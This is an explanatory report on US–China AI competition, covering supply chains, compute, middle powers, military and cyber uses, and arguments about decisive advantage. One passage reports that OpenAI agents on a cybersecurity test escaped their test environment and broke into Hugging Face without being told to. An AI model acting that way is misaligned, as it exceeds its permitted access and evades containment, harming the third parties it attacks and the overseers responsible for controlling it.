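# AI and the world order: whether the US–China arms race in AI is becoming a technology cold war, and what it means for middle powers

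## What an arms race and a cold war in AI would mean

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence and compete over it. Their companies build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and both governments regard AI as a source of economic and military strength. Since 2022 Washington has used export controls, which forbid the sale of technology or require a license for it, to keep the best AI chips out of China. Beijing has put money and political support behind making its own chips. Commentators often call this competition an arms race, and some call it a new cold war. Whether it is a cold war matters to other countries too, because they would come under pressure to pick a side.

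The events of one week in November 2026 show why it is not obvious whether the US–China arms race in AI is becoming a technology cold war. On Monday 16 November the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely, through data centres in other countries. On Wednesday President Donald Trump landed in Shenzhen for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and President Xi Jinping met him on the red carpet. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that Xi had not personally welcomed another leader at an airport since taking office in 2013. The two men met on Thursday, the day the chip rule was due to take effect, and agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new controls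 in the same week.

Rivals can hold friendly meetings during a cold war. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed an arms-limitation agreement in Moscow in May 1972, and both countries went on building weapons. Trade restrictions do not prove that a cold war exists, because the United States also imposes them on countries that are not its adversaries. The November rule requires licences for some advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

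### Two terms and four marks

An AI arms race is a build-up of AI capability in which each state speeds up because it fears the other's progress. It covers more than weapons. Evidence for a race has to show one side reacting to the other. If American companies would have built the same data centres to sell the same products without a Chinese competitor, their spending is a boom and is little evidence of a race. *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Trump's remark of 13 September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", which is at least evidence of how the president sees the matter.

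Such a race is dangerous because of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe, so both arm. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, and that many prefer "technology race". She also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues (2022) that combines the security dilemma with the features of a patent race, where the first to finish gains most. In that model, competition is especially dangerous when rivals are closely matched, and spending on safety can raise the risk because it encourages a state to deploy an immature system sooner.

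A technology cold war is a lasting rivalry, short of direct war, that shows four marks. Historians of the years 1945–1991 disagree about who started the Cold War and when, but these features run through most accounts of it:

1. A build-up in which each side answers the other. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. The Americans tested a hydrogen device in 1952 and the Soviets tested theirs in 1953.
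2. Separate technology and trade systems. From 1949 Washington and its allies coordinated bans on strategic exports through a committee known as CoCom, while the Soviet Union and its allies traded largely among themselves. The parallel in AI would be two sets of chips, software and models, with little passing between them.
3. Blocs in which third states are expected to choose. NATO dates from 1949 and the Warsaw Pact from 1955. Some states refused, and in 1961 India, Egypt, Yugoslavia and others founded the Non-Aligned Movement, but even they had to define themselves by the choice they declined.
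4. Rival political systems, each offered as a model. In March 1947 President Harry Truman told Congress that nearly every nation had to choose between "alternative ways of life", and Moscow presented communism as the future of every country. Selling AI abroad would not be enough to meet this mark. The seller would have to be promoting a way of governing along with the product.

Some signs of an arms race or a cold war can appear without the others, so it makes sense to test each one separately. Two states may race each other in AI while still trading with each other, and third countries may take chips from one and models from the other.

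### The AI supply chain

AI depends on a supply chain that runs from mines to software. Brookings (2026), the Washington think tank, finds choke points all along it, where there are so few suppliers that one of them can hold up everyone else.

Minerals are at the bottom, and China is strongest there. Experts cited by The Straits Times say it controls roughly 80% of several layers of the hardware that humanoid robots need, including rare-earth magnets. China also banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which the electronics industry uses, but later suspended the ban. In energy, the next layer, China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, considers the American lead in data centres fragile because of domestic constraints such as grid capacity and permitting.

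Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes how American technology also depends on optics, measuring equipment, wafers and materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea. But US rules cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, so Washington has a say over where some European machines may go.

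An advanced AI chip usually needs the work of at least three countries. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips in the world's large AI data centres, and Taiwan makes the vast majority of them, as ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix supply memory for AI systems, which *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation (2026)* lists among that country's assets. Chips are the part of AI where China is weakest. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Chinese suppliers are nevertheless winning their home market, partly because American and Chinese rules keep foreign competitors out. The market-research firm TrendForce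 projected that they would take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

America's strengths include data centres full of such chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

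The United States and China are closer in models. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public ones, but China leads in open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone with enough computing power can run and adapt them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, almost matched its leading American rivals when it came out in 2026. The United States released 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight, according to figures from South Korea's science ministry cited by Brookings.

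The last link in the chain is applications, in offices and factories. American companies dominate general-purpose software platforms, while China dominates robots. China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024 and had about 2 million at work, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan. China is therefore strong mostly at the two ends of the chain, in minerals and robots, and weak in the middle, which American export controls target.

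### How much each side has

Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, is the most common yardstick, and every figure for it is an estimate. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records and domestic production data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves under a fifth for everyone else. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe's share is roughly 5%.

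The gap was still widening in the first half of 2026, when the American share of new compute rose to 78%, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's figures. China's share is larger by number of chips, at about 18%, but many of its chips are weaker models, partly because of the export controls.

China's share of the world's compute is probably somewhat higher than 10%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it at about an eighth by counting everything Chinese companies can use, including smuggled chips and capacity they rent in foreign data centres. The US rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to cut off the rented capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) also treats its own figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little.

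Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share is close to the 72% above only by coincidence, since that figure counts compute by location, and these companies also build abroad while other owners have chips in the United States. Owners do not use all of their compute themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts it as belonging to those cloud companies.

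The difference between where AI computing hubs are and who owns them matters most for Europe. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), a University of Oxford study, examined nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the global market, three each from the United States, China and Europe. It found 132 hubs equipped with AI chips. The EU has the most, with 27, against 26 in the United States and 22 in China, as ITPro reported. But American companies run 87 of the 132 hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. A German firm that rents AI compute in Frankfurt may therefore depend on a company under US jurisdiction.

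The Oxford count dates from June 2025, leaves out private clusters, and treats small and huge hubs alike. People also tend to overstate its results. GZERO Media, for example, wrote that the United States and China control 90% of global computing power, but *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, applies the 90% only to data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

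Investment is even more lopsided. US private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China, according to the *2026 AI Index Report* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The Chinese figure understates the national effort because it leaves out much of what the state spends. The report's economy chapter estimates that government funds put $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Even if all of that money had arrived in the last ten years of the period, and the state had kept up the same pace in 2025, American private investment would still have been about nine times China's private and state investment combined.

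Capital spending, the money companies put into buildings and equipment, is larger still. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment expected the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion that year on computing clusters, about 2% of US GDP. By September Brookings cited an expected total above $700 billion for the same five companies that own most of the compute, though not all of it goes to AI. This spending shows who can afford to compete but not why they do, since spending driven by customer demand would look much the same in the accounts as spending driven by fear of China.

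### Who counts as a middle power

In AI, a middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that does not build the leading models. This excludes the United States and China but includes countries as different as Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and France. The European Union is not a state, but it belongs with them because it makes rules and signs agreements for its members.

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition of "middle power". Some classify states by material and military strength, others by how they behave in multilateral institutions or what they call themselves. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that writing on AI uses the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies other than the United States and China. They think this leaves out too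 much, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. They instead define an AI middle power as a country where no frontier developer has its headquarters, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how others deploy their models.

Even that line is hard to draw. Schwab and colleagues place it at 10^26 operations in training, the threshold in a California law on frontier AI. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere build general-purpose models that fall below it on estimated compute, so one much larger training run could move either country across. Britain is hard to classify for another reason, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American parent.

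The label "middle powers" also covers countries with very unequal bargaining power. Unlike most of the others, the Netherlands and South Korea each hold a choke point that the leaders cannot easily replace.

### Chronology

- July 2017: China's State Council publishes a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- October 2022: The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them.
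- February 2025: R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, briefly matches the top American model, according to The Next Web (2026).
- October 2025: Washington and Beijing agree a tariff truce, which they later extend to 10 January 2027.
- June 2026: A US directive bars foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company suspends them for all users until Washington lifts the controls.
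- June 2026: The EU joins Pax Silica, a US-led group of states cooperating on supply chains for AI.
- July 2026: China launches the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with 29 founding members.
- September 2026: Xi visits Washington, and the two governments agree to open a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.
- November 2026: The United States extends its chip controls to remote access, and Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen three days later.

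## How AI could change which states hold power

A country with better AI gains power over others only if it turns the AI into something they want or fear, such as a larger economy, a more effective army, access to their secrets or a product they cannot do without. Companies can do some of this too, sometimes against the wishes of their own governments. The effects arrive at very different speeds. The US military used AI targeting software in a war in 2026, while a change in the relative size of economies would probably take a decade or more.

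### Economic growth

Richer states can pay for more soldiers, research and foreign aid, and small differences in growth add up. If two economies start out equal, and AI lifts one to 5% annual growth while the other grows at 2%, then after ten years the first would be about 1.63 times its original size and the second about 1.22 times. The faster economy would be about 34% larger than the other after ten years and twice as large after 24.

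Some experts expect a much bigger effect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. If that raised the leader's growth to 20% a year while a rival of equal size grew at 2%, the leader's economy would be about five times as large as the rival's after a decade. But the survey records opinions, and nobody has observed growth this fast in an advanced economy.

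The clearest economic effect so far is the surge of investment in data centres. Construction raises GDP while it lasts, whether or not the data centres later raise productivity, but imported chips offset part of the gain.

The time it takes to adopt AI may slow this effect. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, the political scientist James Fearon explains that a computer that solves a well-defined problem can produce a new drug fairly directly, but a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, production lines and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with each other. If the growth gap in the example opened only after five years, the faster economy would be 16% larger after ten years instead of 34%. One school of thought holds that adoption matters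 more than invention in deciding which country gains.

The gap between the leading country and others also depends on how much of AI's benefit stays there. A company in Seoul or São Paulo can raise its own productivity by renting an American model or downloading a Chinese one. AI could therefore speed up growth in the leading country without changing its relative position much.

### Military force

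AI can help an army find targets, choose between them and assign weapons faster than the enemy can move or hide. The best recent evidence comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. US commanders used the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images, into one picture of the battlefield. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

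In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. The Maven Smart System cut much of this work to several minutes, according to officials involved in a Pentagon investigation cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that in exercises before the Iran war, 20 soldiers with Maven did work that had occupied 2,000 people during the Iraq war. If even a tenth of that saving holds in combat, countries with small armies could run much larger campaigns, provided they have the missiles.

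It is hard to tell how much Maven sped up the strikes in Iran. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss its performance, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The United States would also have had overwhelming air power without it. The speed of the strikes did not bring victory. By July the head of US Central Command had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets, yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

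The war also showed that rapid targeting can repeat old intelligence errors. On the first day, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. US intelligence still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images showed that walls had separated it from the base by 2017. One analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not linked to the main targeting database.

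Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and none of their members reviewed the site. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. On the officials' account, people made the main mistakes, but using Maven left them less time to notice those mistakes and led some to think they didn't need to check.

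Iran is also a poor guide to a war between equals. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* (2025), the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon argues that AI will matter most in defending against very large attacks, because human staff could not allocate interceptors quickly enough. He says China could fire at least ten times as many missiles and drones at Taiwan as Iran fired at Israel. Fearon guesses that better targeting will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. But he accepts that China could use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

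### Cyber operations and intelligence

Intelligence agencies collect far more information than their staff can examine. Satellites photograph the whole surface of the Earth several times a day, as O'Hanlon points out, and machine learning can search those images for ships and missile launchers. Cyber operations have also been limited by staff, because breaking into a well-defended network takes skilled people a lot of time.

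In 2026, AI models began to loosen the limit that the supply of trained hackers puts on a state's cyber operations. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to an opinion article in The Jakarta Post. Nobody had told them to attack the company. If agents can do this unprompted, a state that directs them could run many operations at once, limited more by its computing power than by its number of trained hackers.

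AI also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps payments and government messages private. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers at each company had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had already told the US government. In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), they say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which NIST, the US standards agency, issued to protect data against future quantum computers. The companies now plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

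Three US agencies had announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries. The agencies expect this kind of AI to spread to criminals and hostile states, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026).

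A government that learns of such a weakness first can repair its own systems while other countries' systems remain exposed. Its spies could also try to read messages they recorded earlier. Washington got this head start because the companies that build the strongest models are American. Their statement mentions consultation with the US government and no other.

But such a head start may not last. The post-quantum standards are public, so any country can adopt them, and other laboratories may make the same discoveries. The NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

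Rivals may also steal AI companies' work. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, cites a Financial Times finding that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or slightly below the third of five levels on RAND's security scale. At that level, they can withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states.

### Control of supply

A state or company that controls something others need can charge more for it, attach conditions or refuse to supply it. In AI, this power rests on physical infrastructure as much as on software. The abstract of *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security (Chapter 8)* (2026) describes a rivalry that increasingly depends on control over chips, computing infrastructure and data centres, even as AI capabilities spread quickly.

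A supplier's power over a country depends on what the supplier controls. Chips keep working after delivery, so a chip embargo mainly limits new data centres and takes years to have its full effect. A cloud provider can close an account in a day, and the owner of a closed model can cut off users just as quickly. In June 2026, for example, a US directive barred foreign users from two Anthropic models. The developer of an open-weight model has much less control because users can keep running the copy they downloaded, although they may still want the next version.

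New technology could let suppliers cut off access to chips after selling them, as they can with cloud services. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage suggests in Kreps and colleagues' collection that access to advanced chips should depend on the buyer meeting safety and security standards, as a way to enforce an international agreement. Suppliers could switch the chips off remotely if inspectors confirmed a serious breach. But a government could use the same switch against a country it merely disagreed with, which gives buyers a reason to avoid such chips.

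Countries can also lose leverage by using it. Ryan Hass, a China specialist writing for Brookings, argues that American export controls pushed Chinese companies to depend less on American products, so Washington gave up leverage it could have used later, for example to deter an attack on Taiwan. Hass concedes that China wanted self-reliance long before the controls, but thinks they made its campaign larger and faster. Progress on chips has been slow, though. Four years after the first controls, Huawei's output of AI computing power is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

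Two states can also each control supplies that the other needs. China's ban on gallium and germanium exports, since suspended, shows that it can respond to chip restrictions by restricting minerals.

### Companies as powers in their own right

Private companies build frontier AI models, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons and decided who could have them. These companies now have budgets comparable to those of states. The seven largest American technology companies, the Magnificent Seven, are on track to spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026, according to an opinion article in The Jakarta Post. Only the United States spends more than that on its military.

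The comparison slightly overstates the companies' power. The $700 billion is the total for seven competing firms, an average of about $100 billion each. They spend it on data centres that are expected to earn money, and they have no armies. They can, however, refuse to cooperate. At a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, the frontier AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord, while Microsoft and Amazon declined.

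The history of Maven suggests that one company's refusal may not stop a military AI programme. The Pentagon started the programme in 2017 with Google as its AI contractor. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and the company let the contract lapse. Palantir later became the main contractor.

Anthropic's model Claude then became part of Maven, and military staff used it to question the system in ordinary language. Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for fully automated strikes or for tracking US citizens. The Pentagon objected, and by April 2026 it was considering Google, xAI and OpenAI as replacements, according to Newsmax. Yet Claude stayed in the system during the first weeks of the Iran war because the military had no substitute ready, Republic World reported.

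Both companies could delay or embarrass their government, but neither could stop the programme, because other firms were willing to take the work. A smaller country that depends on one American supplier has fewer alternatives. Washington can also give American companies orders, as the June directive showed, so their power over foreign customers is partly the US government's.

### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

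Gains through these channels could be large without letting one country rule the rest. Some analysts expect more than that. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals, and the usual route to it is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. The argument has four steps:

1. AI speeds up AI research. Better models help to design their successors, which then help to design still better ones.
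2. The leader pulls away, because each improvement makes the next one come sooner.
3. The leader uses its AI to find a way around its rivals' nuclear weapons.
4. With no fear of retaliation, the leader can dictate terms to everyone else.

Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already show the early stages of the research feedback. They also cite sceptics, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubt that it would lead to an explosion in capability.

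How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the pace of progress. Suppose that AI capability, on some scale, doubles every year, and that one country is six months ahead. Its AI is then about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every three months, the same lead makes it four times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. So the leader can pull far ahead in capability even if its lead stays at six months.

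The calculation assumes that the follower must go through each stage alone, but it can also copy or steal, which is why the time it needs to catch up matters so much. Hatz describes work by the philosopher Toby Ord on the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its extreme secrecy. Ord concludes that key ideas about powerful AI would leak too and rival teams would stay close behind.

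Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to destroy an attacker's cities after suffering a nuclear attack. In an interview with Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment discuss three ways AI might remove this capability. AI could help find and destroy all of an enemy's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or make missile defence much better.

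Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that superintelligent AI could find nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Writers at the Institute for Law & AI are unsure that he is right, but note that if he is, the first country to have such AI could demand tribute or annex territory. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a slower route to power, in which superintelligence raises a country's industrial output so much that it outgrows all others.

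The argument works only if every step holds. Four steps that each had a 70% chance, given the ones before, would have a combined chance of about 24%. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates that a country would have less than a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage even if it alone had superintelligence. He also points out that the AI might refuse to help its own government subdue other nations.

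### Fearon's reply

Fearon's chapter in the RAND collection is about nuclear deterrence. Until 1945, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, and nuclear weapons removed that requirement. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous to attempt. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

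He answers the argument from growth the same way. A state with an economy many times larger would buy more tanks and drones, but it still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed enemy.

To escape this situation, a country would need either a first strike that disarms its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. If an attacker faced 200 weapons and had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all would be only about 13%. At 99.9% it would still be about 82%. The defender can also make the task harder with decoys or by moving its weapons at random.

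A cyberattack on the command system would avoid this arithmetic, since it could block every launch at once. Fearon replies that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. States can also isolate nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks. He suggests protecting links that must use radio with both strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. The weaknesses reported in December 2026 are a reason not to rely on encryption alone. Codes that are truly random, secret and never reused do not depend on a hard mathematical problem, so AI could not break them by finding a better method.

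Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course in flight, and decoys are cheaper than interceptors. A state that no longer trusted its missiles could deliver bombs in other ways. Russia, worried about American missile defence, is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and he sees no reason why a state could not smuggle in small nuclear devices. Most of these countermeasures do not require advanced AI, so a country that had lost the AI race could still use them.

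Fearon makes a strong case against the claim that a leader in AI could safely dominate another nuclear power, but it has gaps. Countermeasures take time to build, and he accepts that a rival's speed in building them would depend on its politics and organisations. A sudden jump in AI might leave a state with a small or poorly protected arsenal too little time to build them. He also acknowledges that he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds.

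Rendall and colleagues object more generally that humans trying to predict what superintelligence could do may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon responds to such arguments that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy could protect against it. Racing to build it first would not help either, because nobody could trust even their own government with that power.

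Nuclear deterrence protects only states that have nuclear weapons or a reliable ally that does. Fearon expects AI to help armies take territory from non-nuclear opponents, and sometimes minor territory from nuclear ones. Most middle powers have no nuclear weapons of their own, so a rival's limited military lead threatens them more than it threatens China or the United States.

### Whether an American lead makes the world more stable

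Leaders may act on a fear of domination even if Fearon is right that domination is out of reach. Karl Mueller argues in another chapter of the RAND collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are correct. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the strongest version of this fear in Beijing, in which China would expect the Communist Party to lose power, or the country to stop being a great power, if the United States alone developed superintelligence. A government that believed this might sabotage American AI projects or consider attacking them, and it would have good reason to speed up its own.

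The historian Hal Brands argues in *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), a book he edited, that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as skilled people. Brands's view appeals to those who think a clear leader discourages challenges, but US advantage also gives Washington's rivals a strong reason to try to close the gap.

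Other contributors to the book weaken Brands's case, as Alnajar shows in a review. The foreign-policy writer Mark Leonard expects AI to become a cheap commodity that everyone can buy, which would erase the advantage of being first. Brands himself writes in the conclusion that first movers are eventually overtaken. Alnajar points out that Brands applies this to America's rivals without asking what it means for America.

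In a chapter that draws on experiments and war games, Jacquelyn Schneider finds that fear is much less likely than anger or overconfidence to make leaders strike first. That counts against the prediction that China would attack out of fear of American superintelligence. It also suggests a danger in Brands's position, since a country that believes its lead keeps the peace may become overconfident. War games are imperfect evidence, because the players know that nobody will die. Alnajar notes that the book has no Chinese or Indian contributors and none from the Global South, although people there would also have to live with the results of an American lead.

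## The case that a technology cold war has begun

Historians, technology executives and members of a congressional commission are among those who think a technology cold war has already begun. They believe, as Brands does, that the United States must keep its lead in AI, and they expect China to keep trying to take it. They disagree about whether the contest is welcome and how it should be fought.

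### How the idea spread

In September 2017 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The political scientist Michael Horowitz quotes the remark in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of 62 academic publications on the subject, traces the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in Wired by Nicholas Thompson, then the magazine's editor, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer. Thompson and Bremmer meant it as a warning, as their title, "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All", shows.

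Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, soon presented the cold war as a fact. In Chang, Auslin and Ferguson's *The Growth of Chinese Power and Influence* (2019), he describes how the trade war that Trump began in 2018 turned into a technology war over 5G phone networks, AI and quantum computing. He also saw an ideological divide, with Xi reviving Marxism as the basis of party doctrine. In *America and China Are Entering the Dark Forest*, published by mid-2020, he called "Cold War II" both inevitable and desirable, partly because it had pushed the United States to work harder on AI.

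Ferguson thinks the new cold war differs from the old one. He told an interviewer for the Hoover Institution in 2023 that the Soviet economy never exceeded 44% of the size of America's, whereas China's, adjusted for price differences, overtook America's in 2014. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little, and few Soviet citizens lived in America, but 350,000 to 400,000 Chinese students were there in 2019. Ferguson thinks China's closer ties to America help it learn American secrets, which makes it a more dangerous opponent. These ties also weaken his case for calling the rivalry a cold war, because separate trade systems are one of the marks of one.

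Some Chinese scholars shared his view. Ferguson quotes Yao Yang of Peking University, who said in April 2020 that a new cold war already existed "to a certain degree". Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University expected a purely technological cold war, without proxy wars or nuclear brinkmanship. The Chinese government rejects the idea and, when Washington restricts technology, accuses it of a "cold war mentality".

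Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, is known for the "Thucydides trap", his theory that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. In 2020 he and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, applied this thinking to AI in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, which described AI as a race that the United States "can and must win". They expected America to keep a narrow lead for five years and China to pass it soon afterwards, because China had more data, more computer scientists and a more determined government.

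Allison and Schmidt have so far been wrong about who would lead in AI, since American companies still make the strongest models. They thought that "brain power matters more than computing power", but computing power has turned out to matter a great deal, and China is short of it. They were right that China would become a serious rival, and it has overtaken the United States in some uses of AI, such as industrial robots.

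In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay, *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, that superintelligence could follow soon after, and that the US government would end up running the AGI project. He also argued that a long lead would make AI safer, because a country two years ahead could stop to fix a dangerous system, while a country two months ahead would be afraid to.

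That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal in its *2024 Report to Congress*. It asked lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. It also wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and to give the project's supplies a top defence priority. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. On the same day the journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter objected that they were proposing a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

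Companies were also promoting the race. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published a full-page advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports. Scale AI works for the Pentagon, so it stood to gain if Trump agreed.

Trump adopted the language of a race. On 23 July 2025 his administration released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, and the White House promised a new era of AI "dominance" in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). In November he launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). But the mission uses AI to speed up scientific research,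 and private companies still build the frontier models, so it is not the programme the commission wanted.

By September 2026 Trump was using the race as a reason not to slow down. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. When reporters asked Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down, he replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses 'very negative forces' warning over AI risks* (2026). He repeated the line at the United Nations that month, with "superintelligence" in place of AI. In *USA und China*, the historian Harold James says he thinks Xi is caught in the same zero-sum logic. James recalls that in 2018 Xi likened AI to the lead goose of a flock, a means of reaching global leadership in science and technology.

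### The argument in five steps

The people in this history emphasise different things, but their reasoning has a common core:

1. The prize is very large. The country that leads in AI could gain an economic and military advantage that others would struggle to undo.
2. Neither country can verify what the other intends to do with its AI.
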